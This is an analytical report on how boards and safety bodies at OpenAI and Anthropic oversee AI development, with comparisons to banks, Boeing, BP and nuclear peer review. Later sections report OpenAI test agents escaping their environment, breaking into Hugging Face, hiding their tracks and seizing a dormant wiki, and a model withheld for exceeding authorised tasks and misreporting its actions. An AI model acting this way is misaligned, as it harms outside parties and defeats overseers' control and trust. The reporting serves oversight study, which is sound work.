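In banking, many firms can be compared, rather than starting from a single disaster. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored more than 70 American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management from 1995 to 2010. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives and earned more relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the directors' risk committee met often and had an independent member with experience in finance.

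Banks with higher scores before the 2007–2008 crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better share performance during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was also followed by less exposure to extreme losses in the next. This fits what happened at Wells Fargo, whose chief risk officer had little authority over the division that caused the scandal. But cautious banks may both hire powerful risk officers and make safer loans, so the risk officers may not account for all of the difference.

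*The Credit Crisis Around the Globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) compared the share returns of large banks in many countries between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks whose boards were more shareholder-friendly, by the usual measures of good governance, had lower returns.

This could happen even if the directors did their job well. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion and debts of $95 billion, so its shareholders own $5 billion. It can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 billion or losing $15 billion, which loses $2.5 billion on average. But shareholders gain $10 billion if the bet succeeds and lose only their $5 billion if it fails, because creditors or taxpayers bear the rest. Their average gain is $2.5 billion, so a board devoted to shareholders should approve the bet.

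Beltratti and Stulz's result is a correlation, and some boards may have taken risks that looked sensible in 2006. But it suggests that a board can be independent of management and still be bad for safety. Ellul and Yerramilli measured whether somebody inside the bank had the job of limiting risk and enough status to do it, which seems more relevant.

### Peer review in nuclear power

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching people work and comparing what they do with best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant and presents the results to the company's chief executive and board.

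The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a poorly run plant costs more to insure even before it has an accident. At an annual meeting, chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, but the public never sees the grades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO with its power to shut a plant down.

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), shows why this last power matters. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the regulator closed it after finding that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter blaming senior management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

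No American nuclear plant has had a meltdown since INPO began, and plants now run about 90 per cent of the time, up from less than 60 per cent around 1980. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the regulator also became stricter and better operators bought many of the plants. Its reviews have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure.

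Nuclear companies also have an unusual reason to be honest with each other, because they rarely compete for the same customers and an accident at one plant could close every plant. The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted an institute like INPO for offshore drilling, independent of the oil industry's lobby. But the industry set up its institute in 2011 as part of the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobby group.

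### Which arrangements seem to work

The table compares what each board had to work with.

| | Safety committee | Directors' source outside management | Outside inspection | Outside penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing before the 2019 crash | No | None | FAA, which let Boeing do much of the checking | Fines of $12 million in 2015 |
| Boeing before the 2024 blowout | Yes | A new route for employees' complaints | FAA, whose oversight investigators found ineffective | $2.5 billion criminal settlement in 2021 |
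| BP's drilling in 2010 | Yes | Independent expert, but only for refineries | A weak offshore regulator | Mostly after accidents |
| American nuclear plants | Varies | INPO's reports | INPO and the regulator | Higher premiums, or closure |

A safety committee is worth having because someone then has to put safety on the agenda, but Boeing and BP show that it isn't enough. A separate reporting line helps more if it covers the whole business and the person reporting through it has some authority, as the better risk officers did.

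Outside inspection seems to matter most, but inspectors depend on what companies tell them. A Boeing pilot misled the FAA about the MCAS flight-control software, and the FAA then deleted all mention of it from its report on pilot training. INPO's teams rely less on what companies tell them because they watch the work themselves and know how to do that work.

The timing of a penalty may matter more than its size. Boeing's criminal settlement was large, but it came two years after the crashes. A higher insurance premium or a closed plant costs a company money while there is still time to prevent an accident. It also gives directors a reason to act even if they don't understand the engineering.

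This evidence comes from two companies, one industry and two studies of banks. Boeing and BP are in the table because something went wrong, and the table omits companies that had the same arrangements and no disaster. Nobody has tried nuclear-style peer review without a regulator behind it, so it is impossible to tell how much INPO would achieve alone. Peach Bottom suggests it would achieve little, since years of INPO's criticism did less than the regulator's single order to close the plant.

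## What can the boards of AI developers stop?

Most of the boards in those industries answered to shareholders. OpenAI has given part of its oversight to the directors of a nonprofit foundation, and its competitor Anthropic has given part to the trustees of a trust. Neither group answers to shareholders. Both have a safety mandate and can choose directors of the company they oversee, but only the OpenAI foundation's directors have a published power to halt the release of a model.

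### OpenAI's agreements with two states

In 2024, the year after Altman's dismissal and return, OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and began to review the plan. OpenAI dropped it, and in October 2025 both offices agreed not to object to a different plan if OpenAI met certain conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's conditions, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract that OpenAI signed, contains California's.

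Under these terms the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation through a special class of shares. While the foundation holds those shares, only it can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On most matters the directors balance profit against the mission, but on safety and security they must consider only the mission.

If holding back a model for three months would cost $2 billion in sales, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the danger of releasing the model. OpenAI's directors have to ignore the loss if the delay is a safety issue, but OpenAI has not explained what it counts as one. Releasing a model that can break into computers surely counts, but giving safety researchers 5 per cent of the company's computing power instead of 20 could be a safety issue or an ordinary business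 choice.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board has the most direct power. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its authority over earlier stages is less clear. It oversees and reviews safety practices in "model development and deployment", which is less than a right to stop development. The California agreement also calls for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. Starting a large training run might well be such an action, but the contract is not public.

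The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more of the Foundation's special shares or, with some exceptions, create other shares that carry votes for directors;
- change its charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Foundation's rights.

Budgets, data centres and training runs are not on this list.

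California and Delaware kept some oversight. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its own right to appoint directors. California can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes under the agreement. Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes. Notice gives a public official time to go to court before a deal closes, but not the power to veto it.

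### Two boards with the same members

In September 2026 all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. The exception was the SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, whom the agreements bar from the company's board. If the Foundation's directors replaced the company's board, they would mostly be removing themselves. Altman, whom the company's board is supposed to supervise, was on both boards when the structure took effect.

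The agreements required a second Foundation-only director within a year. After ten months OpenAI had not named one, though it had added two directors to both boards. Each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. Most directors on OpenAI's company board must be independent, but that board decides who qualifies.

Overlap does have an advantage, because a separate Foundation board would know much less about the business, and executives might tell it less, as in Adams and Ferreira's model. Kolter avoids part of this problem by attending the company's board meetings as an observer. He must also receive whatever information its directors regularly receive, and anything further they are told about safety. But like the directors of Wells Fargo, he won't see a number if managers leave it out of the board's papers.

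The SSC's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation could probably get such staff, because the company must provide the services and people the Foundation reasonably needs, without charge. If the two disagree about what that includes, the Foundation's board decides. This is the closest the published terms come to a power over spending, and it covers only the Foundation's own needs.

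### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) with five trustees and a special class of shares for electing directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), by three lawyers who helped to design the trust, reports that the company chose the first trustees, who choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements are meant to keep trustees from having a financial interest in the company. In October 2026 the four sitting trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and one seat was empty.

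At first the trust could elect one of five directors, and its share was to rise to a majority over time. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority. One of those appointees resigned in May, and loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, on the forum LessWrong, that the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three trust-appointed directors and three others, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

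Anthropic then sold shares to the public, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The prospectus, first filed publicly on 26 October, describes a new share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. This share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, but not on the election of the trust's directors (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). If most of the founders can't agree how to use it, its votes follow the public's. The share disappears once their company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

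The Tech Portal describes the trust as electing four of the seven directors, but its hold on the fourth seat is weaker than on the others. An Associated Press report, Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, sets out the terms:

- The trust elects three directors by itself.
- Other shareholders elect three, so the founders' 50.1 per cent decides who they are.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

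The trust therefore can't install a majority that the founders oppose. It can refuse to nominate the founders' candidate, but an empty seat would again leave the board split three to three. Once seated, a seventh director has some protection from both sides and may be the most independent person on the board.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts Anthropic as a controlled company because the trust elects most of the board. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee. That committee limits the trust's power over the board. Guo and Masulis's findings about nominating committees suggest that having an insider on one matters.

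The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit points out. It would have to elect three directors willing to dismiss him and persuade a fourth. The directors would then have to consider whether the staff would leave with him, a risk OpenAI's board discovered in 2023.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. When the company filed its prospectus, the members were Vas Narasimhan, who is also chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both directors. Press accounts of the prospectus don't mention any power for the committee to halt a release.

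In one respect, the trustees have a better right to information than Kolter does. According to Morley and colleagues, they can request anything reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, whether or not the company's directors have seen it. They have to know what to ask for, however, and the company can refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly excessive effort. The company must also tell the trustees in advance about certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

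### Who can change the trust

Morley and colleagues listed three ways to amend the arrangement:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree.
- The trustees and the company's directors agree, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough majority of stockholders acts without the trustees.

The lawyers called the last one a failsafe to protect stockholders if the trustees misuse their powers. The required majority grows over time, but the lawyers did not give the figure.

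In early October 2026 the trust agreement was still unpublished. In the company's charter, loops found that nobody could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent, and inferred that any way for stockholders to override the trustees must be in the trust agreement. An earlier LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that such an agreement could easily leave the trust with no real power, even if its drafters didn't intend that.

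The founders' new share may also have changed who can use the failsafe. Suppose the required majority is 75 per cent (an invented figure) and the founders' 50.1 per cent counts towards it. The founders could then change the trust with the support of about half of the public votes, while public shareholders couldn't change it without the founders. If the founders' share doesn't count, large investors have more influence. Outsiders would need to see the documents to know whether it counts.

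Enforcement also differs from OpenAI's. Morley and colleagues explain that the company, or stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, can enforce the trust agreement, and they describe no role for a public official. If the trustees become too deferential to the company, the company and these stockholders may welcome it and not complain.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have nothing like the SSC or the trust. DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014 and then spent years asking for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, so that no single company would control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. Google DeepMind's safety councils consist of its own staff and executives, so they are part of management.

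At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chairman and has a majority of the votes, so shareholders who disagree with him can do little. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta pushed back for years when activist investors raised children's safety at annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue. Meta's Oversight Board rules on social media posts and has no authority over AI models.

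Elon Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by 2024. It now belongs to SpaceX, whose stock market listing concentrated power with Musk. At Anthropic, a founder at least has to win a vote among the seven founders.

### How far the powers reach into plans and spending

The table compares the published powers. The last column describes ordinary company boards, which have more legal authority over spending than either special body but no safety mandate.

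| | OpenAI's Foundation and SSC | Anthropic's trust | Boards of Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseers | The Foundation's board | The sitting trustees, after consulting the company | Shareholders, with founders holding most of the power |
| Who can remove them | The Foundation's board | Fellow trustees can decline to reappoint them after a year | The same shareholders |
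| What they can stop | A model's release, a sale of the company, a change of mission | Nothing directly, but they can replace three directors, and a fourth with the nominating committee's consent | Anything, in law |
| What they must be told | The SSC's chair gets what the company's directors get | Advance notice of some major actions, and most of what they request | Mostly what managers report |
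| Do they approve budgets? | No | No | Yes |
| Do they approve computing allocations? | No published power | No | They can |
| Do they approve training plans? | Perhaps, under an unpublished contract | No | They can |

Neither special body has a published right to approve a budget or decide how the company uses its computers. They can influence these decisions only through the directors they appoint, who have the usual authority of a Delaware board. Anthropic says the trust selects directors and advises the board and the company's leaders. This advice might change a plan, but the company can ignore it. New York's control board, by contrast, could reject the city's financial plan.

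The promises both companies have made about training come from management. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, calls for stopping further development when a model reaches a critical level. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei pledged to pace both training and deployment for as long as safety required, in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Under the published terms, the trustees can hold him to this only by replacing directors.

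A power to halt releases also comes late in the process. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and would then bring in $5 billion. Cancelling it before training starts costs the company $2 billion in lost profit. After training, the $3 billion is already spent, so refusing to release the model costs the full $5 billion. The directors of the glass manufacturer had the same problem with their half-built factory. OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission is a good answer to this problem if they follow it, but Anthropic's directors are still allowed to weigh the money.

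Some dangers also arise before anyone proposes a release. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models, they broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A veto over releases could not have prevented the break-in, but a right to approve how the company trains and tests its models might have.

Spending may be the larger gap. By the time of its listing, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. The trustees may have received notice of some of these contracts, but no published document required their approval. If the trust elects more cautious directors next year, they will inherit these commitments, and the company will have to keep selling powerful models to pay for them.

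### Will the structures hold?

The people who designed these structures are the most confident in them. Morley and colleagues think the trust can commit Anthropic to safety while letting it earn profits for investors, though they also call it a modest experiment. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. That probably reassured investors, but it is also a reason to doubt that the trust could remove a reckless chief executive.

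Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the agreement envisions a "pretty active role" for the SSC. This is a fair reading of the text, but we can infer little from it about whether part-time directors will use that role against colleagues who sit on both boards.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's offer for Twitter to show what a public benefit charter can do. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth, so its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider whether a buyer would be a good owner. At Anthropic, a buyer would also need the founders' votes. Gadinis is less hopeful about the trust, because trustees who disagree with the company's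 decisions would have to make the effort to remove directors and might not be able to remove a majority.

Others expect AI developers to put profit first even without a takeover. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the investors and employees a laboratory can't do without will pull it towards profit despite its unusual structure. The staff letter that brought Altman back is good evidence for this view. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She worries that competition, including from Chinese developers with looser safeguards, will lead American companies to reconsider theirs.

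The published terms seem better suited to Gadinis's example, a sale or a new mission, than to Kreps's, which is competition. Each of the first two is a single event that somebody has to approve, and the Foundation's consent and the founders' votes are real obstacles. Competition affects hundreds of smaller decisions about schedules, staff and computing power, most of which never reach the SSC or the trustees.

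Gadinis thinks Anthropic's listing could help by giving the trustees and everyone else another source of information, because a public company has to disclose more and faces questions from more people. But Boeing, BP and Wells Fargo were also listed, and their investors learned about the worst problems only after the damage was done.

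## How have safety overseers at AI developers used their powers?

Before OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), it made a promise about safety spending that its directors could have checked. In July 2023 the company announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It said that over the next four years the team would get 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, was also a director at the time.

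Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips and that it never received anything close to 20 per cent.

The pledge would have been hard to enforce as worded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's computers could do 100 units of work a year in July 2023. The researchers might have expected 20 units every year, but managers could have read the pledge as 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If capacity then grew tenfold, 5 units would be only 0.5 per cent of it, and managers could still claim to have kept the pledge.

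The directors could have prevented this by fixing the amount of computing power at the start and asking every quarter how much the team had used, which takes no knowledge of AI. It is unclear whether they did. The board in office when OpenAI made the pledge broke up four months later, and the next one spent its first months dealing with Altman's dismissal and return. The closest parallel in ordinary companies is decoupling, in which a company announces a plan but doesn't carry it out. As with unfinished share buybacks, though, there may have been an honest reason, because chips were scarce and paying customers needed them too.

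### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

About two weeks after Leike left, OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC. Its first members were four directors, including Altman, and five employees, among them the chief scientist and the heads of security and safety systems. Six of the nine therefore worked for the company whose safety they were supposed to oversee. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and new director, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first job was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety practices.

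The review led to a committee more independent of management, as Altman and the employees were no longer members. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices*, published in September 2024, describes a panel of four directors: Zico Kolter as chair, Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Company leaders would brief it on the safety tests of major models, and it would be in regular contact with the safety teams.

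For more than a year, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had ever used this power. In an Associated Press interview in November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether it had halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential (The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*). In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" (Not For Private Gain). He said it had also caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that there had been no pushback.

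Kolter's testimony is the best evidence so far that the SSC has changed what OpenAI's managers did. The usual obstacles do not seem to have prevented it from doing so. Kolter testified under oath, but as a director of an organisation that Musk was suing, he also had reason to show that its oversight worked. He did not name the delayed models or say how long the delays lasted. If each lasted a few days, managers had little reason to object. A three-month delay that let a competitor release first would have tested the committee's authority much more.

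Informal delays may matter as much as formal ones. At OpenAI, the committee could delay a model's release by asking a question, without anyone recording a disagreement. The Israeli directors in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study asked for information far more often than they voted against the chief executive.

### What the committee knew about Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible.

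Some employees had seen warning signs. According to Not For Private Gain, a team noticed agents communicating with each other in May but did not understand how serious this was. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI paused the tests after the agents crashed a server on 4 July, then resumed them three days later.

Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two employees had told top executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could be released on time. They apparently added no security measures.

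It is not publicly known whether any of this reached the SSC before the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the subsequent investigation. According to a Ukrainian report, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), Kolter had still not commented publicly on the year's incidents by early September, and OpenAI had not answered a question from the news site TechCrunch about his view of them.

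If executives kept the warnings to themselves, the committee lacked information, much as the Wells Fargo board lacked the dismissal figures. If the committee received the warnings and let the tests continue, it failed to act on what it knew, as the Wells Fargo board did with Tolstedt.

For about a week in July 2026, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known who had attacked Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to cover their tracks. This has no good parallel in an ordinary company. At Wells Fargo, for example, someone always had the number that the directors wanted. At OpenAI, even a director free to call any employee could not have found out that week who was responsible, so better access would have helped only with the earlier warnings.

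### Reporting problems afterwards

In September OpenAI introduced a system for disclosing unexpected behaviour by its models. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, researchers report a problem to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. This could reveal problems sooner. But if these leaders choose which reports reach the SSC, the committee will still depend on managers for bad news. Boeing had a similar arrangement before 2019, in which employees' concerns went to a review board of middle managers and stopped there.

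Managers had already decided that at least one episode was not worth disclosing. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known that its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI explained that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before. That may be a reasonable standard for telling the public, but a safety committee should still hear about such cases, because a pattern is easier to see in several small incidents than in one.

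In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI and had examined the incident. The three researchers said OpenAI was punishing them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. The company denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information.

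The three fired researchers then wrote to the SSC and published the letter, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and companies do have to protect their secrets. But employees who believe that speaking up is dangerous keep quiet, even if they are mistaken about the danger. The committee could counter this by giving staff a private way to reach it and by investigating the three cases itself. It is unclear whether it has done either.

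### The critics and a new director

In a September 2026 critique on Not For Private Gain, two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, objected to the overlapping boards and the OpenAI Foundation's apparent lack of oversight staff.

Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists the Foundation's appointments that March, which included a chief financial officer, a director of operations, and leaders for work on disease, AI resilience and civil society. These jobs all involve giving money away or running the Foundation. It planned to spend at least $1 billion during the year, so it could easily have afforded a few people to help the SSC.

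At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The critics see this as a sign that the Foundation's leaders have forgotten its oversight role, though they may be reading too much into an answer about staffing. Still, a part-time committee without staff cannot follow the whole company however hard it tries, which was also true of the directors of General Electric.

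The critics also found that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had not changed since April 2025. The company had promised to review it at least once a year, and may have done so without changing anything. But the policy was also supposed to set out safeguards for models with critical capabilities before OpenAI had such a model. OpenAI rated Astra critical for hacking without having updated the policy. On 18 August the company had announced that it would write new safeguards and slow its training in the meantime.

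In 2024 OpenAI said that the SSC would approve a single safety framework for the whole company. Checking whether a policy is up to date is one of a committee's easiest tasks, because it only has to put the policy on its agenda once a year. If the committee did approve the framework, it should have noticed that a critical model was coming and that the promised section was missing.

On 9 September, soon after the critique, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. He attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. Alongside Kolter, he became the second director that the Foundation needed under the agreements with California and Delaware, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a site run by critics of the company, notes that only two of the eleven directors now meet this requirement and calls the appointment the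 bare minimum.

Christiano's appointment meets only the minimum in numbers, but he is an unusually strong candidate by Hambrick and colleagues' four tests. He has the expertise, having led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) until 2021. He has never needed convincing that the risks are serious. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, and writes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. As a former employee he is not a complete outsider, but he left five years before he joined the board. Time may be his weakest point, because he kept his job as a government adviser on AI, though he withdrew from work there on OpenAI and on testing models.

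Kolter now has a colleague who understands the technology, has no seat on the company's board and can back him up.

D'Angelo's independence is less clear. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, he, Altman and Greg Brockman personally owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the agreements with the states. A director in this position might pass every formal test of independence and still lose money if OpenAI trained fewer models. But D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so he does not always agree with management.

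Christiano thinks the world should judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. Little of what the SSC does meets this standard. OpenAI has to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. That report would be an obvious place to say when the committee delayed a model and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack. The first one was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI does not seem to have published it by late November. It might not contain much anyway. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* points out that the board of a public benefit corporation decides what to report about the benefits and harms the company causes.

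### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

In late September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, the manager who heads safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users accurately what it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

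Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) again presented the delay as the company's own decision. It says a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it goes to customers. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the company's internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" leaves open whether the committee must see every decision or only those that managers send it.

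On the public evidence, managers held back the model, but the SSC could have influenced them. It might have asked for more data, as Kolter said it often did, and left managers to draw the conclusion. Or managers might have expected it to refuse, as Jiang and colleagues suspected of some managers in China. But managers also had other reasons for caution that autumn, since another incident like the Hugging Face one would have been very bad for a company hoping to sell shares to the public.

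One could distinguish these explanations by comparing managers' first case for releasing the model with their final decision, and by examining any questions the committee asked in between. OpenAI has not published these documents. Until it does, the episode is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a release for safety, but weak evidence about the SSC.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has been slow to fill seats, including those of its own trustees. It had five trustees when Anthropic described it publicly in September 2023. Two, including Paul Christiano, had left by April 2024, and the next new trustee did not join until June 2025, so a trust designed for five trustees had three for more than a year.

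The trust also took about two and a half years to get a majority of its appointees onto Anthropic's board. It then let that majority lapse by not replacing a director who resigned, the same mistake that OpenAI's old board had made in 2023. An overseer that controls appointments loses influence the longer a seat stays empty, though the trustees may have had good reasons for taking so long. They need candidates who understand AI and have no conflicts of interest, and the company was preparing to change the board's structure for its share sale.

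The trustees are not known to have removed a director or publicly opposed a decision by management. In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards for increasingly capable models, in a way that many people would have expected the trustees to care about. The policy had committed the company to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. According to the news site Semafor, the new version dropped this commitment for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

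Earlier versions of the policy let the board change it after consulting the trust, so the trustees could advise on the change but not veto it. The change also came two months before their appointees became a majority of the board. The trustees' advice is not public. They may have objected and been overruled, or they may have agreed, since the argument about competitors is a serious one.

Anthropic changed its promise openly instead of quietly ignoring it, so this case is closer to the soft budget constraint than to decoupling. A promise to pause, like a threat to refuse money for overruns, is easy to make in advance but hard to keep, because stopping means losing customers and staff to competitors. Giving the trust a veto over the policy could have made the original promise more credible, which is a good argument for doing so.

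### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups, which thezvi describes in detail. The table gives the terms of their first assessments.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
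|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months. To publish what employees say, it needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run. METR had proposed a much broader survey |
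| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks. It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects are useful, and some of their terms are good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

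However, the terms fall well short of Altman's promise, as Thezvi says. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Balesni said that in the week he left the company, auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in their access, although Altman had already promised them far more.

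Wells Fargo's internal auditors had a similarly narrow view of their job. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, watch a whole nuclear plant at work and report to the company's board. OpenAI's assessors could partly make up for the SSC's lack of staff if they reported to it as well as to the company, but it is unclear whether they will report to the SSC.

The August investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests what outside assessors could achieve with enough access. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records, and they helped reveal how large the incident had been. But they came in after the damage was done, when the incident already had wide public attention. An assessor who finds a small problem when the public is paying less attention will have less leverage.

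### The White House accord and the states

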